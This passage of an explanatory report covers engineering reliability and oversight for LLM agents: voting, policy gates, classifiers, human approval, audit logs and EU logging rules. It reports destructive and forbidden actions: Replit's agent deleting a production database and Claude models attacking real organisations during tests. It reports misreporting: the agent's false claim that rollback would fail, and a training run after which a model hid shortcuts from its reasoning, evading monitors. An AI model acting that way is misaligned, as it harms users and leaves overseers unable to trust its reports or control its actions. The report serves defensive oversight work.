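The average also overstates the benefit for a typical program. Without the one very bad program, the mean for a single version would have been 173, so much of the improvement to 130.99 comes from outvoting that program. Voting is still useful to someone who cannot tell a good program from a bad one, since the worst result fell from 10,469 failures to 419.

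Using different tools or programming languages gave little protection. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The experiment used one specification and one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so repeating it might produce different counts. The specification has also been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

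### Contest problems and Colombian law

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and dropped solutions that failed basic tests. Average reliability, defined as the chance of passing every test for a problem, was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. The five-way vote achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, which implies that a five-way vote with independent failures would have reached about 0.95.

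The choice of model mattered most. Five programs from one model achieved 24% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt style made almost no difference. No combination did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures with different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem about connected regions of a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same error of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Comparing only test results would have overestimated the diversity of the errors. The study left out the largest models of its time. It also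 used contest problems, which are clearer than most specifications, and Nogueira and colleagues expect independence to be even harder to achieve in ordinary software.

Voting looks worst in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, or about 19 fewer correct answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

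Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but this depends on what the vote is compared with. The vote scored well above the 15 models' average accuracy of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. However, it scored far below the roughly 98% that 15 independent voters of that average accuracy would have reached.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. That is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Some of the shared errors may also be due to the questions rather than the models. A few of the hardest depended on a document the models did not have or on a court ruling from after their training, and one contained a misprint.

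### Why voting worked in some cases

| Task | Voters | Without a vote | With a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues | Repeated runs of one model | About 1 error in 1,000 steps | No errors in 1,048,575 steps |
| Missile interceptor, Ron and colleagues | 3 programs | 387.44 failures per million on average | 130.99 |
| Contest problems, Nogueira and colleagues | 5 programs | 0.88 on average, 0.98 for the best model | 0.91 |
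| Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues | 15 models | 0.746 on average, 0.905 for the best model | 0.843 |

MAKER had the best result even though it used copies of a single model, which should be the least independent voters. The prompt already contained the correct rule, so the model's errors were mostly slips in applying it, and another run seldom repeated them. Voting removes such slips, but it does not remove a misconception that most of the voters share. For example, a program that calculates the wrong circle makes the same mistake whenever the input calls for that calculation, and a model that treats a repealed law as still in force will keep giving the wrong answer.

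Using different models helps only to the extent that their misconceptions differ. Ghanem notes that models from different companies still learn from much of the same public text. Changing the information that each voter receives may work better in some cases. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of council meetings. All three use the same model, but with different examples. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. Meyerson and colleagues similarly suggest paraphrasing the prompt between votes for stubborn steps.

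An organisation with trusted reference answers can often do better than a vote by finding its best model and using that alone. In the legal test, this would have given 19 more correct answers and used one model call per question instead of 15. Without reference answers, a vote offers some protection against relying on a bad model, as it did in the missile experiment.

The retailer can estimate the benefit of voting before paying for it by running a sample of past requests ten times each and comparing the results with decisions its staff have checked. Suppose 60 of its 100 monthly errors come from 600 requests that the agent gets wrong one time in ten, and the other 40 come from refund requests for faulty goods, which it always refuses because the written policy is wrong. A five-run vote would reduce the 60 errors to about five, using up to five times as many model calls. The other 40 customers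 would still be wrongly refused. Correcting the policy document would help them without any extra runs.

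## Checks on an agent's actions before they take effect

Voting makes some wrong refund decisions rarer, but others still get through. The money leaves only when the agent calls the payment tool, so the retailer can try to stop these mistakes by putting a policy gate between the agent and the tool.

### One refund from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle, and the agent proposes to refund $40 to the card that paid for it. The gate could handle the proposal in six steps:

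1. Identity: the gate gets the customer's account from the login system and checks that this account placed the order.
2. Permission: it checks that the agent may use the refund tool and that the money would go back to the original card.
3. Amount: it reads the price from the order record, subtracts any earlier refunds and compares the remainder with the proposed $40.
4. Human confirmation: refunds over $200 wait for a member of staff, so this one goes straight on.
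5. Execution: the gate sends exactly the call it checked, with a unique number so that a retry after a network error cannot pay twice.
6. Rollback: the payment stays pending for an hour, and staff can cancel it during that time.

If a check fails, the agent receives the reason and can propose another action. The gate checks proposals against the retailer's records instead of the agent's account of the case, because an agent that has misread an order will also describe it wrongly.

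### Limits on what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The refund agent has to read orders and propose refunds, but it has no reason to delete orders or change prices. An allowlist enforces this by naming the permitted tools, recipients or commands and blocking everything else. If a programmer later adds a tool that issues gift cards, the agent cannot use it until someone puts it on the list.

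The retailer needs spending limits per order and per day as well as per payment. With only a $200 limit on each payment, an agent stuck in a loop could pay a $150 refund 60 times in an hour, for a total of $9,000. A circuit breaker stops the agent altogether when its behaviour looks abnormal, for example after 100 refunds in an hour when the usual number is about 14. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one that makes it go back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

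Reversible transactions limit the damage from mistakes that get past the checks. A retailer, for example, can cancel a pending payment but cannot unsend an email. Checks can therefore be more lenient with actions that are easy to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the user's project without a check because the user can review the edits in version control.

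### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user had repeatedly told it not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Replit*. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

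The agent was still able to delete the database despite the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company had started to separate development databases from production ones automatically, according to Tom's Hardware. With that separation, the same mistaken command would destroy only test data. Replit also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The false claim about the rollback suggests that staff should also check the database system, rather than rely on the agent, to find out whether they can recover the data.

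An agent can also skip a confirmation it is supposed to request. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. If the gate holds the payment until the user confirms, the agent cannot skip this step.

### Fixed rules

The simplest checks are ordinary code, which always returns the same result for the same proposed action and records. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four such checks on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the written policy forbids. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error.

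With the rules in place, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement. Blocking actions helped the agent finish its work because a forbidden cancellation would ruin the final database, and the agent could try something else after a refusal. On one task, though, it kept proposing changes that the gate refused and failed all five runs.

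The researchers also compared each blocked action with the reference solution. The cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked an action, and it accounted for almost all of the benefit. The baggage rule was right only 2 of 42 times. It was just as predictable as the cancellation rule, so it would have kept blocking the same legitimate changes until someone audited it.

Engineers can save work by having a language model translate a written policy into rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) did this once per policy and then used ordinary code to enforce the rules. They measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules.

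| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In the airline tests, the gate refused 226 attempts, and the agent made only a third as many changes as before. In the retail tests, the agent was almost as active as before, so inactivity does not explain the fall in violations there. The share of completed tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount in either set of tests, but the airline agent became significantly better at completing a task two, three or four times in a row.

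The violation rates without a gate depend on how strictly one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, those rates fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the gate reduces them further to 2.6% and 5.3%. Yu and colleagues ran these tests with a 26-billion-parameter open model, and a stronger agent would probably break fewer rules even without a gate. But Reddy and colleagues found that OpenAI's larger GPT-5.2 still triggered their rules in 43 of 250 runs.

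Many of the translated rules were defective. A clause requiring the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything became a rule that also blocked the authentication tools, so no conversation could have proceeded. NOMOS checks rules for such contradictions before using them. When the researchers switched the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Other mistakes appeared only when the researchers replayed old conversations. In a telephone-company test, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the payment requests in successful runs.

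Fixed rules cover only what someone foresaw and wrote down. Of the 40 violations that got past the retail gate, 21 fell under two policy clauses that the translation into rules had missed, one of them about where a refund should go. NOMOS also refused some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows for its cheapest tickets. The handwritten rules used to test the gate contained the same misreading, a common-mode failure that comparing the two sets could not reveal.

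A gate also cannot enforce a rule if it lacks the facts to apply it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share a folder of onboarding documents with a new engineer. One file with a harmless name contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing the agent can read reveals this. Five models carried out between 54 and 59 of 60 such requests. A content-only filter classified 68.8% of cases correctly, compared with 93.0% for a gate with access to records about documents, people and permissions. Wu and Gong built those records for the test, so accuracy would probably be lower at a company whose records are out of date.

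### Learned classifiers

A language model can judge actions that nobody wrote a rule for. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, proceed immediately. Most riskier actions, such as running a command, first go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

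Anthropic tested the two-stage check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower one reduced this to 0.4%. But adding the slower check also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

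In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The refund agent could face the same problem when a customer writes "please sort this out", which might mean a refund, a replacement or an answer.

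The classifier did much worse in an outside test, missing 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which never reach the classifier. Both tests used selected actions, so neither 17% nor 81% is a miss rate for ordinary use. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on which actions the testers choose.

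Checking actions with a language model also takes longer than checking them with fixed rules. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check every change in the airline tests, an average run took 37.1 seconds, compared with 21.3 seconds when they used their fixed rules. The rules needed about three microseconds per decision. Task success did not differ significantly between the two methods.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-based checkers take authorisation into account. For example, a refund may be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager withdraws it, even though the refund is the same. The researchers gave eight checkers 160 such cases, half of them permitted. Two checkers got every case right. Another, which looks for unsafe content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests.

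Their results also show why testers have to count the lawful actions that a gate blocks. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed written review, it let through no forbidden requests but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. The software could not read most of the reviews, and it blocked every action without a readable verdict. When the researchers made the model use a fixed format, 71 lawful requests went through and still no forbidden ones, so counting only forbidden requests would not have revealed the improvement.

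### Asking a person

Many systems require a person to approve each action. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a programming session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects.

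Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadline pressure instead of growing trust. It suggests that requests show whether the user can undo the action.

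Better information helps people judge an agent's proposed actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

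| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last drop in the share of unsafe actions let through, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. Even with the best version, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long as with a short description. At 33 seconds each, checking all 10,000 refund requests would take staff about 92 hours a month. If only 500 exceed $200, checking those would take less than five hours, and staff would have few enough to read properly.

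People can also set rules in advance instead of reviewing each action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the two approaches with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Those who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer.

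The rules protected so little because participants avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Yan recruited extra participants for the group that wrote rules, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Some approvals may also have reflected what participants wanted, since most people in every group were happy to allow one of the seven actions, a phone call to check a flight.

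### Two gates in a row

A retailer might combine a rule with a classifier, or a classifier with a person, hoping that each catches what the other misses. Suppose an agent proposes 50 harmful actions and each check misses 10% of them. One check alone lets 5 through. Adding a second leaves 0.5 on average if the two checks' misses are independent (50 × 0.1 × 0.1), but still 5 if both miss the same actions.

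| | One gate | Two gates, independent errors | Two gates, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Good actions blocked | about 100 | about 198 | about 100 |

Because harmful actions are so rare, even a single gate blocks more good actions (about 100) than harmful ones (45). If staff need $5 worth of time to release each good action, adding an independent second gate costs about $490 and stops 4.5 more harmful actions. The second gate pays for itself if a harmful action costs more than about $110. If it stops only 2.5 more harmful actions, that threshold rises to about $200.

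In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier and human testers missed many of the same dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught only 6. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

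In tests by Jing and colleagues, a second gate did more harm than good. On 1,215 requests taken from existing permission systems, the model Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one forbidden request and wrongly refused ten lawful ones. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests. A second gate is more useful if it relies on different information from the first. For the refund agent, a rule that compares the payment with the order and a person who reads the complaint would probably miss mostly different errors.

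### Testing the gate itself

All these calculations assume that the gate is switched on and works as its owner believes. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a control it relied on had not been working. It had been testing its Claude models on exercises in which they had to break into fictional computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the exercises, knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it.

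In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September, adds a fourth incident and corrects that explanation, concluding that the models also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

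The company had relied on a statement about isolation without verifying it. It acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet before the exercises would have helped reveal the problem. A basic version of that check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

Anthropic then ran its other safeguards on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated. These results concern models instructed to attack computers, so they give little indication of how often the same safeguards would miss a refund error.

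Testers can check a gate's basic mechanics with a fixed set of proposed actions whose correct outcomes they know. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test with sixteen calls that would change data. The confirmation gate executed every call that the simulated user approved and blocked every call that the user declined. An earlier version also routed calls consistently, but its confirmation request showed only the tool's name. A person could have approved a refund without seeing the amount, so testers have to check what the request shows as well as the outcome.

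The retailer's test set could include a $4,000 refund on a $40 order, a second refund on the same order, a payment to a different card and several refunds that should go through. One or two cases on each side of a limit may be enough to test a fixed rule, but a classifier needs many more. Even if it blocks all 100 harmful proposals in a test, it could miss 3% of such proposals, since a classifier with that miss rate would block all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The gate should also log its decisions so that staff can find its mistakes later.

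The set should include a case where the gate's own code, or a database it relies on, fails. Reddy and colleagues designed their rules to let an action through if the rule's code crashes, because they did not want bugs to block good actions. A retailer would probably want a crash to block payments instead. It can find out what its gate does by disconnecting the order database in a test environment and proposing a refund.

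## Records that let a failure be traced

A gate stops only the mistakes that its owner thought to check for, so some wrong refunds will still go out. Staff then have to find out what happened, which other customers had the same problem and what to change. How much they can find out depends on what the system recorded while it was running.

### One wrong refund, reconstructed

Suppose again that someone mistakenly restores an old copy of the refund policy in May. In June the finance team notices a $60 refund for a clearance jacket, although the current policy excludes clearance goods. A usable trace of the run that issued the refund would contain the following records.

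| Record | Entry for this refund | What staff learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, prompt version, tool versions, settings | Nobody had changed the model or prompt since April |
| Input | The customer's message of 14 May | The customer described the jacket correctly |
| Retrieved sources | The order record and version 7 of the policy | The agent should have had version 8 |
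| Model calls | The full text sent to the model and its replies | The model applied version 7 correctly |
| Tool calls | A refund of $60 on this order, accepted | The amount matched the price |
| Permissions | The agent's account, its $200 limit, the gate's decision | The payment was within the agent's authority |
| Human interventions | None | No member of staff had reviewed the case |
| Effects | The bank's payment number | The money left the company |

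The saved model calls show that the model followed version 7 of the policy, which allowed returns of clearance goods, so staff can rule out a misreading. The document system's log shows that an employee restored version 7 on 3 May. Staff then search for runs that retrieved version 7 and find about 10,000, of which 130 paid refunds on clearance goods. Finally, they rerun the jacket request, changing only version 7 to version 8, and the agent refuses it.

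If the trace had recorded the policy's title but not its version, staff would have compared the decision with version 8 and blamed the model. They might then have rewritten the prompt while the agent kept using the old policy.

The retailer should also keep traces of runs that ended well. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer does not prove that the agent retrieved the right document. Most customers in May got the right result from version 7, because the two versions differ only on clearance goods. If the retailer had saved only the runs that led to complaints, it would have had little evidence of the mistake, since customers seldom complain about a refund they should not have received.

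Staff also need records of any notes an agent keeps between conversations. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the authority behind each stored item, where it came from, whether staff can recover it and whether the agent may act on it. They cite research in which attackers planted false memories using only queries. For example, a customer might get the refund agent to note that gold members have 60 days to return goods. Without a record of the source, staff could not tell that note from a rule a manager had entered.

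### Records spread over several systems

The jacket case uses records from the agent, the gate, the document system and the bank. Many companies connect agents to such systems through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that replaced each AI supplier's own method. Its July 2026 release lets a company centrally control which agents may use which systems, as it manages employees' accounts. But the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, according to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026).

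The access settings can show that the retailer's agent may use the refund tool, but not which customer's message led to a particular payment. To connect the message to the payment, the retailer can give every run a number and send it with each tool call, so that staff can later collect all the entries with that number. This works only if the tools' suppliers also record the number. With a shared standard, the retailer would not have to arrange this with each supplier.

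### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone who has made an expensive mistake may want to edit the log. A hash function makes such edits detectable. It turns data of any length into a short code, and changing a single character gives a completely different code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a tamper-evident log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

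hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 1 records a proposed refund of $4,000, entry 2 records the gate's approval and entry 3 records the bank's confirmation. If an employee changes $4,000 to $40 in entry 1, that entry no longer matches its hash. If the employee recalculates the hash, entry 2 no longer matches, and so on until the employee has recalculated every later hash in the chain.

An employee who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute the hashes, which takes a computer well under a second for 50,000 entries. The retailer therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside that employee's control, such as an auditor who receives it every night. The auditor cannot read the log from the hash but can use it later to check that the entries it covers have not changed. An employee could still alter or delete entries made since the auditor last received a hash.

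A variant called a Merkle tree makes checking a single entry less work. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. With about 16 hashes, the retailer can prove that a log of 50,000 entries contains a customer's refund, without revealing the other entries.

None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If a faulty payment tool sends $4,000 and records $40, the chain will protect the false figure. If an agent pays through a tool that nobody connected to the log, there will be no entry for the payment and no broken link to reveal that it is missing.

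Finding those errors requires a second source, such as the bank's statement, which the retailer can compare with its log every day. If the statement shows 312 refunds and the log shows 310, two payments are missing from the log. The gate and the payment tool should also write their own entries, so that the log does not depend on what the agent reports.

### Pinned versions and retesting

A trace that names the model is of limited use if the name can refer to different versions. Suppliers often offer both a dated version, which is meant to stay the same, and an alias that they can redirect to a newer one. Yorke used an alias for her study of parliamentary questions, so the model could have changed in the five months between her runs. She also lost the raw outputs of all 17 configurations she had run in April, because someone deleted the cloud environment that held them. She could analyse only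 the eight whose labels and scores survived.

Change control prevents such problems by giving each configuration a fixed identity and requiring tests before anyone changes it. The retailer would use a dated model version and keep numbered copies of its prompt, tools and policy documents. It would record the date of each change, the reason for it and the name of the person who approved it. Using a dated version does not prevent every problem, because the supplier can still change the hardware or software that runs the model.

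Badagi and colleagues treat prompts as specifications of behaviour, which teams should version and retest whenever the model changes. They warn that a change improving 90% of cases may worsen the other 10%. If the refund agent's gift requests are in that 10%, those customers get worse decisions even though the average result improves. The retailer therefore has to compare old and new results case by case and look at each type of request separately.

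How much to retest depends on the change. A new limit in the payment tool mainly affects the gate's tests, and a revised clause on clearance goods affects the requests that mention them. A new model can change any decision, so teams need to rerun the full set. With 2,000 past requests and five runs of each, that means 10,000 runs, as many as in a month of live service. The expense gives teams a reason to skip tests for edits that look harmless, such as a one-word change to a prompt.

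Pinning a model version also only postpones the work of switching to a new one. Badagi and colleagues note that suppliers retire and update hosted models on schedules their customers do not control. A retailer that waits until the last day has to test the new version and switch to it on the same day, so it is better to run the new version on past requests while the old one is still available.

Some agents change themselves, for example by storing lessons from earlier tasks. If the refund agent rewrites its own instructions overnight, a test from the previous day no longer covers it. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change the agent keeps as a numbered repair, and testing and monitoring it like any other. They also want independent checks and human confirmation for consequential changes.

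### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete trace, the cause of a failure can be hard to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find both. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

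*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result on 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding both the place and the type of an error. AI companies have since released much stronger models than those used in either test, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. Both tests also treat the human labels as correct, although two people may reasonably disagree about which of several mistakes was decisive.

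Repeating a run with one part changed gives stronger evidence of what caused a failure than reading the log. Suppose the refund agent wrongly rejects a return. If staff give it the correct policy document and it then decides correctly, the fault was in the retrieval. If it still gets the decision wrong, the model misread or ignored the document. Badagi and colleagues recommend recording every stage of the process because the final answer alone is not enough to tell a retrieval fault from a model fault.

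When an agent's results vary, one successful rerun is weak evidence that a change fixed a failure. If the agent fails in 30% of runs, a rerun succeeds 70% of the time even when the change had no effect. Ten successes in a row would then happen only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Deterministic inference reduces the number of reruns that staff need.

Some causes are not in the agent's trace. The decisive error in the jacket case happened eleven days before the customer wrote, when an employee restored the old policy. Someone who looked only for a faulty step by the agent would find none, because the agent retrieved the document it was supposed to and applied it correctly. Investigators would have to ask the people involved why one employee could replace a live policy without a second person's approval.

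### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself generated text, and it can differ from the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is right. Staff may mistake it for an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Pan and colleagues contrast it with older expert systems, whose rules engineers could inspect directly.

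The refund agent might write that it is refusing a request because 33 days have passed. To find out whether that was the cause, staff can change the 33 days to 20 and rerun the request. If the agent still refuses, something else led to the decision, perhaps the customer's angry tone or a word that often appears in fraudulent claims.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Terms associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts taken that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

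The model was not taking fewer shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by as much, then every 100 at the start (11 of them silent) became 126 at the end (46 of them silent). An investigator who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

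The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a model is unable to leave something out of its reasoning.

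Written reasoning is still worth saving. At the end of Google's run, almost two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning, and each mention gave an investigator something to check. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence, because the model may have taken a shortcut without writing it down.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logging in high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it or puts their own name on it, and its deployer is whoever uses it.

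- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. They also have to monitor the system and, under specified risk conditions, stop using it.

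Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not list the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model version, although an investigator would need all three. It does not mention tamper-evident logs either.

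These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act. The European Commission proposed the regulation largely to give companies more time. Under its proposal, the duties would have applied at the latest from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

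Late technical standards were the Commission's main reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, so it does not have to interpret "relevant events" itself and risk a regulator disagreeing. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. An international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft that year.

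### What 37 policy documents ask for

Yorke compared her experiment with the requirements in 37 documents on AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both sets call for organisations to test AI outputs, monitor them, retest after changes and have people review them where the stakes are high. They leave most choices about measures and pass marks to whoever builds or uses the system.

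The AI Act requires consistent performance but does not specify how to measure agreement between repeated runs. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times but gives no rule for what to do if the answers differ. A UK testing framework mentions a pass mark of more than 80% acceptable outputs only as an illustration.

The documents also differ in what a public body learns about a system it buys. The UK's template for publishing details of such tools lets the body leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. If the specification is blank, neither the body nor the public could tell whether a change in results followed a change of model. The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

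An error rate that is tolerable in exploratory research may be unacceptable when allocating money, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the details open. Yorke accepts this but wants organisations to justify their choices in a short assurance record. The record would name the intended use, the model version and configuration, the cases tested and left out, and the person responsible. It would also report labels that changed between runs, errors that all configurations shared, the rule for sending cases to a person, and anything nobody tested.

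She has not tested whether such a record would improve decisions. Her review covers what the documents require, not whether anyone complies. She coded the passages with AI assistance and checked every entry against its source, but no second researcher coded them independently to measure agreement.

### What outside auditors can see

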